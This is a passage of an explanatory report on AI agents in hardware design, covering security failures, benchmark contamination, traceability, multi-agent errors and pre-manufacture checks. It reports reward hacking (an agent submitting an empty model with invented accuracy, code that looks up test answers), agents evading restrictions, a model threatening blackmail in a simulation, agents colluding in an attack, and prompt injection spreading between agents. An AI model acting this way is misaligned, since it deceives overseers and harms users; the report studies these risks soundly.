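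The security scores in this study are lower than those in HardSecBench partly because a module had to pass every security check, while HardSecBench scores each requirement separately. Code that did not compile also counted as failing both sets of tests. Each model had one attempt, with its reasoning mode switched off, so a commercial agent might do better. But the circuits came from public projects, and the models may well have seen the secure originals in training, an advantage they would not have with companies' private designs.

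### Misdiagnosed timing problems

Design Conductor, the agent that built a small processor in 12 hours, made several errors of judgment. Most of them concerned the critical path, the slowest chain of logic between two registers, which limits the clock speed. When one version of the processor missed its timing target, the agent started major changes to deepen the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. Krishna and colleagues call this wasted effort that better engineering understanding could have avoided.

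In another case, the agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the critical path. A programmer might speed up software in roughly this way, but a line of Verilog has no fixed delay, since it can describe anything from a single gate to a multiplier with thousands of gates. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the models make this mistake because so much of their training data is software. They say the agent still produced a working processor, but the confusion made timing problems harder to debug.

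The agent recovered from these errors because it could run the whole layout flow and read the resulting timing reports. On a large commercial chip, running the whole flow after every edit can take far too long. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under a more realistic restriction. Each of its 30 tasks gave the agent a circuit that was too slow and timing reports from the circuit's finished layout. The agent could rewrite the RTL code and run a quick timing estimate a limited number of times, but it couldn't lay out the new version, which the researchers did afterwards.

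The best of eight agents, based on GPT-5.4, met the timing target in 53% of the tasks. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro met it in around 40%, and in 23% of the tasks, no agent did. The weaker agents often read the timing report but then made standard edits unrelated to the slow path it showed. Some also accepted a design because a quick estimate looked good, although such estimates often prove too optimistic after layout. When the stronger agents failed, it was more often because they chose the wrong circuit structure. In one task, the failed runs kept trying similar adders and settled for Verilog's built-in + operator, while the successful run switched to a faster type of adder.

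These explanations are less certain than the scores because they come from an analysis of the agents' transcripts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight tested models. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A written procedure for timing problems raised GPT-5.4's score only to 57%, but raised MiniMax M2.7's from 23% to 37%.

A missed timing target usually leads to delay and extra cost, because the timing checks at signoff should catch it. A misjudgment is more dangerous when no tool detects it. For example, if an agent wrongly decides that a lock check is redundant and removes it to shorten the critical path, the timing report will show an improvement rather than an error.

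### The syntax trap

*LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) gives a more general explanation for such errors. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, which rewards code that looks right, whether or not it would work as hardware. Such code can pass shallow checks and fail deeper ones, which the paper calls the "syntax trap".

Verilog, for example, has two kinds of assignment, one that takes effect immediately and one that waits until the end of the time step. If the code uses the wrong one, a simulator may happen to process the lines in an order that gives the right answer, but the manufactured circuit can behave differently. Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that even correct AI-written designs took up 11% to 38% more chip area than designs optimised by people. They also blame a shortage of suitable training data. Hardware code makes up less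 than 0.1% of public code, and timing and layout results are rarer still.

Some of the evidence they cite is already out of date. They report that pass rates on tasks close to real work, such as writing testbenches, range from about 3% to 34%. But *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) reports that an NVIDIA agent called HORIZON solved every problem in the benchmarks it was tested on, including testbench tasks, except one whose own test was defective. HORIZON used GPT-5.3 and worked in rounds, editing the code, running the benchmark's tests and keeping any version that passed. On CVDP, the hardest benchmark, it passed 24% of the tasks after one round and eventually all of them, though one category took 82 rounds.

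An agent that can run tests and try again can therefore correct code that compiles but behaves incorrectly, provided the tests are good enough. TicTacBench and the security benchmarks show that agents are less reliable when feedback is missing or measures the wrong thing. Simulation also misses some errors, since some designs that pass it fail formal equivalence checking.

### Inflated benchmark scores

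A model may also score high because its training data included the test problems or their solutions, so that it can recall an answer without working it out. This is called benchmark contamination. VeriContaminated, a 2025 study cited by Knechtel and colleagues, estimated contamination rates of nearly 100% for VerilogEval in most of the commercial models it examined. Newer models have had even more opportunity to be trained on the problems, which have been public since 2023.

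A contaminated model may not recall every answer word for word, and tests for contamination are indirect. They check for signs such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of a known solution. It is also unclear how much contamination raises scores. HORIZON passed 86% of VerilogEval after its first round, compared with 24% of CVDP. Familiarity may explain some of that gap, but the CVDP tasks are also much harder.

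A company that relies on such scores could easily supervise an agent too loosely, because the company's own designs are private and the model can't have memorised them. Knechtel and colleagues recommend private test problems that change continually. A chip company could make some from its old projects, including bugs that its engineers have already found and fixed.

### Passing the check without doing the work

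Specification gaming means satisfying the stated test or goal without doing what the user intended. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the agent exploits a weakness in the way someone scores its work. A chip design agent under instructions to get a clean report would have several opportunities:

- It could weaken a testbench by deleting the comparison that fails.
- It could waive a warning by adding it to the list of warnings that the team has agreed to ignore.
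- It could loosen a timing constraint by declaring the slow path a "false path", which tells the timing tool to skip it because it never matters in operation.

Engineers do all of these things for good reasons. Tests contain bugs, many warnings are harmless, and real designs have thousands of false paths. So a reviewer can't treat such a change as evidence of cheating, and has to check whether the reason for it is true.

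The measurements come from general and software agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, the agent was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the script that would check its submission, noticed that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. A design agent could do much the same if its coverage target depended on a summary file it could edit.

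Reinforcement learning appears to make models much more likely to game their tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying model with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, used exploits in only 0.6% of runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. In Thaman's experiments, restricting access through measures such as hiding the grader's files cut exploits by 88% without making the agents less successful.

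In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models received a programming problem with a unit test whose expected answer was wrong. They could withdraw, but many instead wrote code that passed the faulty test. Testbenches also contain errors, so an agent that behaved this way could turn a correct circuit into an incorrect one, and the simulation results would appear to improve.

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) included newer ones, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and much longer tasks. Agents wrote whole programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, and could see tests of each feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but the programs from Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

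The gap also grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. On tasks of more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large tasks went well.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected test answers, but an agent that builds each feature without cheating and connects them badly would also score lower on the hidden tests. Thaman counted only specific acts, such as tampering with files or skipping required steps, and found much lower rates. The broader measure may still be more useful to a chip company, because a design whose blocks work separately but fail together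 is unusable whatever the cause.

Yu and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen in hardware. HORIZON could read the simulator's messages and failure traces after each round, and the tests that guided its repairs also decided its final score. An agent in that position may fit its RTL code to the tests it can see, so a pass shows only that the design "satisfies the visible harness". They recommend keeping some randomised tests hidden until the end. They describe this as a risk and do not measure how often it happened. A limited search found no such measurement for other chip design agents, although one may exist.

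An agent may also try to get around a restriction that keeps it from its goal. Thaman, for example, counted writing to protected files as a form of tampering. Design agents often face restrictions, such as read-only folders, missing tool licences and blocks that belong to another team. If an engineer tells an agent to resolve every problem alone and goes to bed, as in Siemens's example prompt, the agent has a reason to look for ways around these restrictions.

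### When a mistake becomes a security fault

An accidental fault becomes a security fault when someone can use it to do something the design should prevent. That depends on what the faulty circuit controls and who can reach it. Leaving a register unlocked is a nuisance if it sets the brightness of a status light, but it lets an attacker read other programs' secrets if the register defines which memory is protected.

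A calculation error can also make a chip insecure. The Pentium's division errors mainly worried people who needed accurate results, but in 2008 the cryptographers Eli Biham, Yaniv Carmeli and Adi Shamir showed that a processor that multiplies just one pair of numbers wrongly could expose a secret RSA key. An attacker who knows the pair can send a message that makes the processor multiply them during decryption, then work out the key from the faulty result.

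A wrongly declared false path is a less obvious case. The chip might work in the laboratory and fail only when it is hot or its supply voltage drops. For most users that is a reliability problem, but an attacker who has the device can lower the voltage on purpose to try to make the processor skip a password check. MITRE's 2025 list also includes weak protection against such voltage and clock "glitches", as CWE-1247.

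Anyone who finds a register accidentally left unlocked can exploit it, whereas a planted Trojan may be usable only by someone who knows its trigger. An accidental flaw may also appear in more than one product. Chen and colleagues found that when a model attempted the same task several times, its solutions often had similar security weaknesses. If several companies use the same model for similar blocks, an attacker who finds a missing check in one company's chip would have good reason to look for it in the others' chips.

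## Why are agents' decisions hard to trace, and what do several agents add?

Suppose engineers find an unlocked debug port in a design that an agent helped write. The agent may have followed a hidden instruction in a supplier's guide, its model may have a backdoor, or a dishonest engineer may have asked for the change. Or the specification may never have mentioned a lock, and the agent left it out. The Verilog may look the same in every case, but the company has to know why the agent wrote it that way to choose the right response. It might need to search other projects for the same guide, stop using the model, investigate an employee or correct the specification.

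### Actions, stated reasons and causes

An engineer who asks why an agent did something may want a record of its actions, the reason it gives, or the actual cause of its choice. These can differ, and each comes from a different source.

| What the engineer wants | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | The agent deleted a lock check, then ran timing analysis | Software outside the model |
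| Stated reason | "The check was redundant" | Text that the model wrote |
| Actual cause | A sentence in a guide, a habit learned in training, or something else | Computation inside the model, which nobody can yet read reliably |

A company can reliably record an agent's actions without trusting the agent, because a language model only produces text. Another program has to open the file or start the simulator, and that program can log every request and result. In Design Conductor, for example, the model sessions reach their tools through separate tool servers. The record is only reliable if the agent can't edit it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) proposes that a hardware project's owner control the acceptance criteria, the tool runs and the records, while the agent may only submit designs and read the results.

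In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a study of AI reviewers, Song (2026) ran 360 review sessions through a coding agent. The agent's main session copied the findings into files without keeping the raw output. Song later discovered that 92% of the descriptions from one run appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Without the raw output, Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output, and excluded the run.

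Even a genuine test record may not show that the current design meets its requirement. Wang separates three questions about a record: whether it came from an authorised run, whether the test was adequate for the requirement, and whether anything the result depends on has changed since. An equivalence report from Tuesday may be genuine and adequate, but it becomes out of date if the agent edits the RTL code on Wednesday.

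An agent's stated reason for a decision is less trustworthy than the record because the model produces the reason separately from the decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model justifying an answer runs a further computation with that answer as part of its input. This computation may not use whatever led to the answer, so the model may construct a plausible story instead.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how to test an explanation. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and calls this generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly", and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation would mention the secrecy. If the model still talks about generosity, its explanation leaves out what changed its answer.

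An investigator could use the same method on the unlocked debug port by rerunning the agent with and without a suspicious passage in the supplier's guide. If the agent left the port unlocked in nine of ten runs with the passage and in none without it, the passage would very probably be the cause, whatever reason the agent gave. But somebody has to suspect the passage first, and the company must still have the original files, the settings and access to the same version of the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can respond differently to identical input, so one rerun would not be enough, and ten reruns of a 12-hour job would be slow and expensive.

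Explanations seem to improve as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which parts of an input mattered by editing those parts to change their own answers. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point increase in how often this worked. Still, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

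Some evidence comes from hardware, too. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether small Verilog modules matched their specifications. By default, the models gave a verdict before a reason, and in 15 responses the reasoning then reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4 31B, for example, called a circuit correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logic function. When Mahmud asked for the reason first, the models got all 15 right.

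Models also reached correct verdicts for false reasons. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal piece of SystemVerilog and never mentioned the reset. This was fairly unusual, as models named the real defect in 94% of their correct rejections. A stated reason is therefore often a good lead for an engineer to check. But even an accurate description of a defect may not be what caused the model's verdict.

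### Is autonomy growing faster than explainability?

In the paper that describes the syntax trap, Youngman and colleagues also tried to measure whether design systems are becoming easier to trace. They ranked 46 works published from May 2023 to February 2026 on two scales, autonomy (how independently a system runs once started) and explainability (how easily a person can trace why it reached a decision). Autonomy rose by 8.8% of its scale per year and explainability by 5.8%. They conclude that systems are making more consequential decisions while their reasoning becomes less accessible.

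The general trend is plausible, but the percentages are subjective. The researchers chose the best-fitting level for each work by hand, numbered the levels and fitted a straight line to the numbers. This treats every step up a scale as equally large, which is hard to justify for these categories. Their table uses three levels of autonomy, "human-guided", "human-in-the-loop" and "full flow", and two people could easily disagree about which of the first two applies. If there are no other levels, 8.8% is only about a quarter of a level per year. The paper gives no margin of error for either rate. Several of the 46 works are benchmarks, which don't design anything, yet the table lists one of them, CVDP, as "full flow".

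A more serious problem is that the explainability scale gives credit for a model's stated reasoning, which may not be the actual cause of its decision. Nineteen of the 46 works got their ranking for "chain of thought", which means that the model writes out its reasoning step by step. Another 14 works offered no explanation. So the 5.8% may overstate how much easier it has become to find out why a system did something. Explainability still rose on the researchers' own scale, but it lagged behind autonomy.

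Youngman and colleagues call this gap a primary barrier to adoption, because signoff requires a link between each design choice and its physical outcome. An article on the industry site SemiWiki about verification agents suggests that explanations an engineer can correct may be among the most important factors in building trust. But chip companies are evidently adopting agents before anyone has closed the gap.

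### Concerns from Synopsys, Rambus and Microsoft

Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering, for its article on agentic AI, that tools for seeing how a model reached its answer exist mainly for the people who build models. Users of a design system generally don't have these tools, so they have little basis for judging whether an answer is suitable.

Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, worried about the lack of supervision during a run. He wanted an automated "conscience layer" that would watch a model's reasoning and intervene when the model went beyond acceptable limits. He thought that no such mechanism existed and that no reasonable person would trust a purely goal-driven system without one.

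Preeth Chengappa, who heads Microsoft's work with the semiconductor industry, said that before a company deploys an agent, developers should validate everything it does, and monitor and store the information that agents exchange. He warned that chip design could otherwise become "the Wild West".

These are opinions rather than findings, and the article predates the long-running commercial agents of 2026. Best's complaint is now partly out of date, because Siemens describes step-by-step tool checks and Cadence's agent runs in a sandbox. But Best asked for monitoring of the model's reasoning, and these measures only check the circuit with a simulator and limit what the agent can reach.

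Borza thought the least risky kind of agent was a simple one that does one task and then returns for feedback. He worried more about groups of agents that run on different models and try to reach a consensus, because they might adapt to one another's behaviour. He connected this concern with an Anthropic simulation in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. That model acted alone, so the simulation is poor evidence about groups, but there are other reasons to think groups of agents create problems of their own.

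### What changes when agents depend on each other

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, often without anyone checking it. *Veri-Sure* (2026) describes a research system in which an "architect" agent turns the user's request into a design contract that lists the circuit's connections, clocks and required behaviour. A second agent writes the testbench from this contract, and a third writes the RTL code from it.

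Suppose the user wants a buffer that refuses new data when it is full, but the architect writes in the contract that it should overwrite the oldest entry. The coding agent builds the wrong buffer, the testing agent checks for the wrong behaviour, and the simulation passes. Veri-Sure also uses formal checks, but a proof would also pass if its requirements came from the same contract. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things fail together because they share a cause. A separate testing agent reduces the danger only if it avoids the same misreading, which it could pick up from the first agent's code or notes.

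An early error does not always spread. In general research on groups of agents, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) notes that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information, and that the damage also depends on where the error enters and which agents receive it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) also allows for errors to shrink, persist or grow along a chain of agents. In the worst case, described in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), agents keep reusing a single false statement until the whole group agrees on it.

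In a chip project, one agent might guess in its plan that a certain path never matters in normal operation. That guess could then reappear in the timing constraints, the test plan and the final summary. A human reviewer would find three documents that agree, with no sign that they all rely on the same guess.

In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a hardware specification and asked for a complete verification environment, including a list of the design's features, a test plan and the testbench. The best combination, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 21% of the 95 tasks. Here too, errors carried over from one stage to the next, and failures often began with an incomplete feature list or test plan. These were stages of a single assignment, but a group of specialised agents would pass each other the same kinds of documents.

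An injected instruction could spread the same way. An agent that reads a supplier's guide might copy a hidden instruction into its summary for the coding agent. The coding agent would receive it as part of the project's own plan, with nothing to show that it came from outside. This is an inference from how such systems pass text between agents, not a demonstrated attack.

Through shared memory, one task can affect another that looks separate. According to Krishna and colleagues, Design Conductor uses its memory when it starts on an unfamiliar codebase or takes in new requirements. The separation between customers should stop an error from spreading to another company's chip, but within one design, a mistake saved early can affect work months later. For example, an agent might investigate a warning on one block, find it harmless and save a note to ignore that warning. Another agent could then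 ignore the same warning on a block where it indicates a real fault. To trace that decision, an investigator would need to find the earlier session that produced the note and the evidence behind it.

Agents in separate environments can also coordinate, even if a company assumes they will act separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident did not involve chip design.

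Finally, using several agents makes it harder to say who is responsible for a change. One agent might propose it, another approve it and a third merge it, while the engineer who started the job reads a summary the next morning. The design repository may show only the engineer's name. On a platform that accepts outside agents, as Synopsys's does, one workflow can also include agents from several companies. If a fault gets through, each company can plausibly blame another company's agent.

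### Can one AI system check another?

Design Conductor includes an example of AI reviewing AI. Before writing the code for the processor's multiplication unit, the system had a subagent review the proposed design. The subagent listed seven scenarios, such as two multiplications in a row and a branch during a multiplication. It reported no critical issues, two major concerns and three minor ones, but its overall verdict was "approve with minor concerns", which doesn't reflect the two major ones.

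Krishna and colleagues published only the beginning of this review, which doesn't describe the major concerns or what the system did about them. The heading "scenarios tested" is misleading, because the subagent reasoned through the scenarios cycle by cycle and did not run a simulation. The excerpt shows that one part of the system reviewed and approved another part's plan, but not that the review found a real fault or improved the processor. The jump bug that Design Conductor later fixed was found instead through a comparison with Spike, which is an ordinary program and not a language model.

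How much a second AI reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Imagine a design with 100 faults and two reviewers that each miss 20% of them. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 faults that the first missed, which leaves four faults (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). If both reviewers find the same kinds of fault difficult, the second might miss 70% of those 20, which leaves 14 (0.2 × 0.7 = 14%). The second reviewer still misses 20 faults in total, because it misses only six of the other 80. A company that tested each reviewer separately and assumed independence would expect four faults to remain, when there would actually be 14.

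These numbers are invented, but language models' errors do overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or architecture. Song cites one leaderboard on which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a company picks the two most accurate models as its reviewers, their errors may therefore overlap more than it expects.

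Song measured the effect on review using 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. However, this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small, had one author, and did not include hardware code.

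Mahmud's results on Verilog suggest that asking the same model again is nearly useless. Three commercial models each reviewed the modules five times, and gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of them. Some of that agreement is expected, because the models were usually right. But taking the majority verdict never improved their accuracy and sometimes lowered it slightly, so their errors were not random. A vote among three models from different providers only matched the best single model, at about 97% accuracy. The modules were at most 134 lines long, and reviewing a whole chip would be much harder.

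A chip company that tests its AI reviewer with simple planted faults could also greatly underestimate how many real bugs the reviewer misses. On 42 of Mahmud's designs, the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 artificial ones, each made by changing a single operator or value.

Wang argues that independence has to come from something other than the number of models, such as separately written requirements, different verification methods, hidden tests, or an approval process that the agent doesn't control. By that standard, Spike was probably a more independent check on Design Conductor's processor than another subagent would have been.

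### The case for using several agents

There are still good reasons to use several agents. A SemiWiki article on Synopsys's platform argues that engineering projects usually stall on coordinating many small problems rather than on one giant one, and that specialised agents can take on these small problems while another agent directs them. Another reason is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Youngman and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models failed completely on designs of more than about 3,500 lines. Krishna and colleagues, however, report no particular difficulty with codebases of millions of lines, which they attribute to how Design Conductor organises its memory.

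A second agent can also correct many of the first one's mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote Python solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed each other's work. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. Claude's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%, fixing 26 programs and breaking five. GPT-5.5's reviews fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13, which lowered the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. So a weaker reviewer with permission to edit can do more harm than good. Hardware reviewers may cause similar harm, since Mahmud's 12 models together rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times. If a coding agent acts on every rejection, it may change correct circuits.

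The evidence that groups of agents design better hardware is weaker than it looks. For designs of more than 200 lines, Youngman and colleagues report success rates of 73% for coordinated systems and 18.5% for simpler agents. But the 73% comes from a single study with its own benchmark, and the 18.5% from a different benchmark and model. Another problem, according to *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), is that two well-known systems, MAGE and ACE-RTL, by default improve their designs with feedback from the same testbench that later grades them.

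But splitting the work among agents can make some decisions easier to trace. When a single agent misreads a request, the misreading may appear only in a very long transcript. In Veri-Sure, the architect agent must write its interpretation in a contract before the other agents begin. An engineer who reads that contract can see that the buffer will overwrite old data and correct the line before any agent has written code or tests based on it.

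## Can checks before manufacture catch a bad design?

If nobody corrects that line in the contract, the faulty buffer goes on to the checks before tape-out. These catch many faults, and some checks produce mathematical proofs. But each check compares the design with something written down, such as an expected output, a rule or an earlier version of the circuit.

### What each check proves and assumes

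| Check | What a pass establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The design gave the expected outputs on the inputs tried | The tests reach the fault, and the expected outputs are right |
| Assertions | The written rules held during those tests | The rules are right, and some test could have broken them |
| Formal property checking | No permitted input breaks the written rule, sometimes only within a set number of clock cycles | The rule is right, and the "permitted" inputs include all real ones |
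| Equivalence checking | Two versions behave identically | One of them is trustworthy |
| Security review | The reviewers found no flaw | They knew what to look for |
| Physical signoff | The layout matches the netlist, obeys the factory's rules and meets its timing limits | The netlist, timing constraints and cell models are right |

Simulation can only sample. Even a 32-bit adder has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to try.

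An assertion is a rule that the simulator checks continuously while the tests run. For the settings register that software should be able to write once and then lock, an engineer could write:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n)
  locked |=> $stable(cfg));
```

This means that if the register is locked, its value must be the same one clock cycle later. In simulation, the assertion exposes the missing lock check only if some test makes a DMA write to the locked register. Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues stress in *AssertionBench* that finding bugs in such corner cases depends critically on the quality of the assertions.

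A formal tool can use the same assertion to search for the DMA write on its own. It treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a solver to check whether any values could violate the assertion. The engineer specifies which inputs can occur in real use, and a mistake there can hide a fault. On larger circuits, the tool may produce only a bounded proof, which covers a fixed number of cycles after reset and leaves later ones unchecked.

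*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026), from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes an agent system that built a small encryption accelerator. The accelerator passed its official tests and 24 further tests. A bounded formal check then found that the circuit ignored a new start signal if it arrived just after a calculation finished, and kept reporting that it was done. The tests had always left several cycles between calculations. The formal tool produced a 12-step example of the failure, and changing eight lines fixed it.

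### Equivalence checking needs a trusted reference

An equivalence checker connects two versions of a circuit to the same inputs and uses a solver to search for any input that would make their outputs differ. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written hardware code, uses this method to compare each answer with a "golden" design, one accepted as correct.

If an engineer asks an agent to make a block smaller without changing what it does, the old version can serve as the reference. In the hypothetical case of the licensed encryption block, comparing the debug logic before and after the job would expose the unlocked port, because the job should not have changed that logic. But a new design has no earlier version to compare against, and adding a feature is supposed to make the two versions differ.

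Some teams use a software model as the reference, as Design Conductor did with Spike in simulation. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes FormalRTL, a system that uses such models in formal equivalence checks. The survey also covers language models that predict whether two designs are equivalent. These can filter out poor candidates quickly, but they don't prove equivalence.

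The reference used to check a design may also come from an AI system. In the imec project, the later, optimised versions of the accelerator had to match the first AI-written version. If that first version had produced a wrong result, later versions would have had to reproduce it to pass.

Physical signoff, which comes later in the design process, can also miss a hardware Trojan. *CktFormalizer* (2026), another system for AI-written hardware, counts a design as physically successful only if it gets through synthesis, place-and-route, design-rule checking and a comparison of the layout with the netlist. A design with a Trojan can get through all four steps because the Trojan's gates are in the netlist and the layout reproduces them.

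### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A tool can report a violation only if someone has written down the requirement in some form. If the specification omits a debug lock, no test or assertion checks for one, and the reference design may lack one too.

Checks before manufacture missed the Spectre vulnerability across the processor industry. The affected processors gave the right result for every instruction, as their manuals required. But when a processor started an instruction early and then discarded it, the instruction could leave traces in the cache, the small fast memory beside the processor, and attackers could read secrets from those traces. The manuals did not forbid the traces, so engineers had no reason to look for them in functional tests.

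A security review is the main opportunity to notice a missing requirement, because a reviewer can consider what an attacker would want and add the requirement. The other checks can then enforce it. The review's effectiveness is the hardest to measure, because there is no complete list of missing requirements to compare its findings against.

### The chance of hitting a rare trigger

A hardware Trojan usually activates only under a rare condition, so simulation can miss it even when the team has written a test that would always detect the harm it does. If a Trojan activates only when an n-bit input equals one secret value, each uniformly random test input has a 1 in 2^n chance of triggering it.

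With uniformly random inputs, each cycle has a 1 in 2^n chance of hitting the value. The chance of missing it in all N cycles is (1 − 1/2^n)^N, which is very close to exp(−N/2^n) for large n. So:

chance of firing at least once ≈ 1 − exp(−N/2^n)

| Width of trigger | Chance of firing in one billion cycles |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | Practically certain |
| 32 bits | 21% |
| 40 bits | 0.09% |
| 48 bits | 1 in 280,000 |
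| 64 bits | 5 in 100 billion |

More computing power barely helps with the rows at the bottom of this table, and simulators are slow on large designs. A simulator that runs 1,000 cycles per second needs more than 11 days to run one billion cycles.

Accidental faults can be just as rare. Biham, Carmeli and Shamir considered a processor that multiplies one pair of 64-bit numbers wrongly, which in effect gives the fault a 128-bit trigger.

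The formula is only a guide because real tests are not uniformly random. Engineers restrict inputs to realistic traffic and add tests for cases that worry them, which may make a particular trigger more or less likely to fire. Testers can also use fuzzing, which favours inputs that have already reached new parts of the design. Rahul Kande told Semiconductor Engineering that his group used language models to choose such inputs and watch for flaws. Fuzzing works best when testers can tell that an input came close to firing the trigger, which they often can't if the trigger is a comparison with a single secret number.

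Even if the trigger activates during simulation, the testbench detects the payload only if it checks something the payload changes. If the payload only copies a key into a register that no test reads, the simulation passes.

### Finding a trigger without guessing it

Formal tools analyze the circuit's logic, so they don't have to find the trigger by chance. Suppose the Trojan switches off memory protection when it receives a particular 64-bit number, and the team has written the rule that an ordinary program must never read protected memory. The solver searches for any way to break the rule, finds that one comparison must succeed, and works out the required number from the circuit, which is hardly more difficult for 64 bits than for 8.

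Formal verification works only if the team has written the relevant rule and the tool can handle the circuit. Large multipliers are hard for solvers, as are faults that appear only after a very long sequence of events. A commercial team would normally prove rules about selected blocks rather than the whole chip.

Structural analysis searches the circuit for arrangements typical of Trojans, such as a comparison of many bits whose result rarely changes but controls something important, so it needs no rule about the particular design. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports that Trojans written in RTL code leave stable patterns in the netlist after synthesis. Its tool, LoRD, follows signals through the gates and regroups single wires into the multi-bit values they came from. It located Trojans better than the top five teams in a contest on the problem.

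A wider trigger is harder to activate by chance, but it needs more gates, so it is probably no harder to spot. However, legitimate circuits also contain wide comparisons, for example to recognise a memory address or check a password, so someone has to examine each suspicious result and decide whether the circuit belongs in the design.

### Where the 44.2% figure comes from

Youngman and colleagues write that 44.2% of designs that passed their testbenches failed formal equivalence checking. This figure describes one model's results on one set of small circuits, but they don't name the model or the tasks, so it looks like a general property of AI-written hardware.

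*RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, July 2025) tested Verilog written by GPT-4-Turbo, which was already an old model at the time. The model wrote code for RTLLM v2, a benchmark of 50 designs that average 46 lines each. Of the code that passed the benchmark's own testbenches, 44.2% failed a comparison with the reference designs in Cadence's JasperGold.

Jin and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from real open-source designs, with testbenches that execute every line of the reference code. On the benchmark's 60 module tasks, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate still fell from 9.4% in simulation to 4.4% under formal checking, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. The rate for o1-preview, the best model, stayed at 13.3%, although it had only one attempt at each task. Depending on the model, formal checking rejected between none and about half of the designs that had passed simulation.

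A correct design can also fail an equivalence check. If the specification leaves an output undefined until the first result is ready, two correct designs may output different values before then. Some of the 44.2% may be harmless differences of this kind.

Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem in November 2026. They took 448 designs that the model Kimi K3 had written or repaired and that had passed the official tests of CVDP, the benchmark on which NVIDIA's HORIZON agent got nearly perfect scores. CVDP supplies no golden designs, so they compared each design with the original code, the file from before someone planted a bug, or a second AI-written solution, depending on what was available. They then checked each difference against the specification and counted a design as wrong only if it misbehaved on allowed inputs at a time when its output mattered.

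By this stricter standard, Wang and colleagues found at least 31 wrong designs, or 7%. One was meant to fix a bug in a network receiver but left it in place, so the receiver still marked every valid packet as an error. Another made a RISC-V processor stop with an error whenever a program stored data at certain address offsets. The true share is probably higher, because fewer than half of the designs had anything to be compared with. Of the 71 comparisons that were conclusive and did not have to allow for a requested new feature, 21 revealed a wrong design.

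### How good are the tests?

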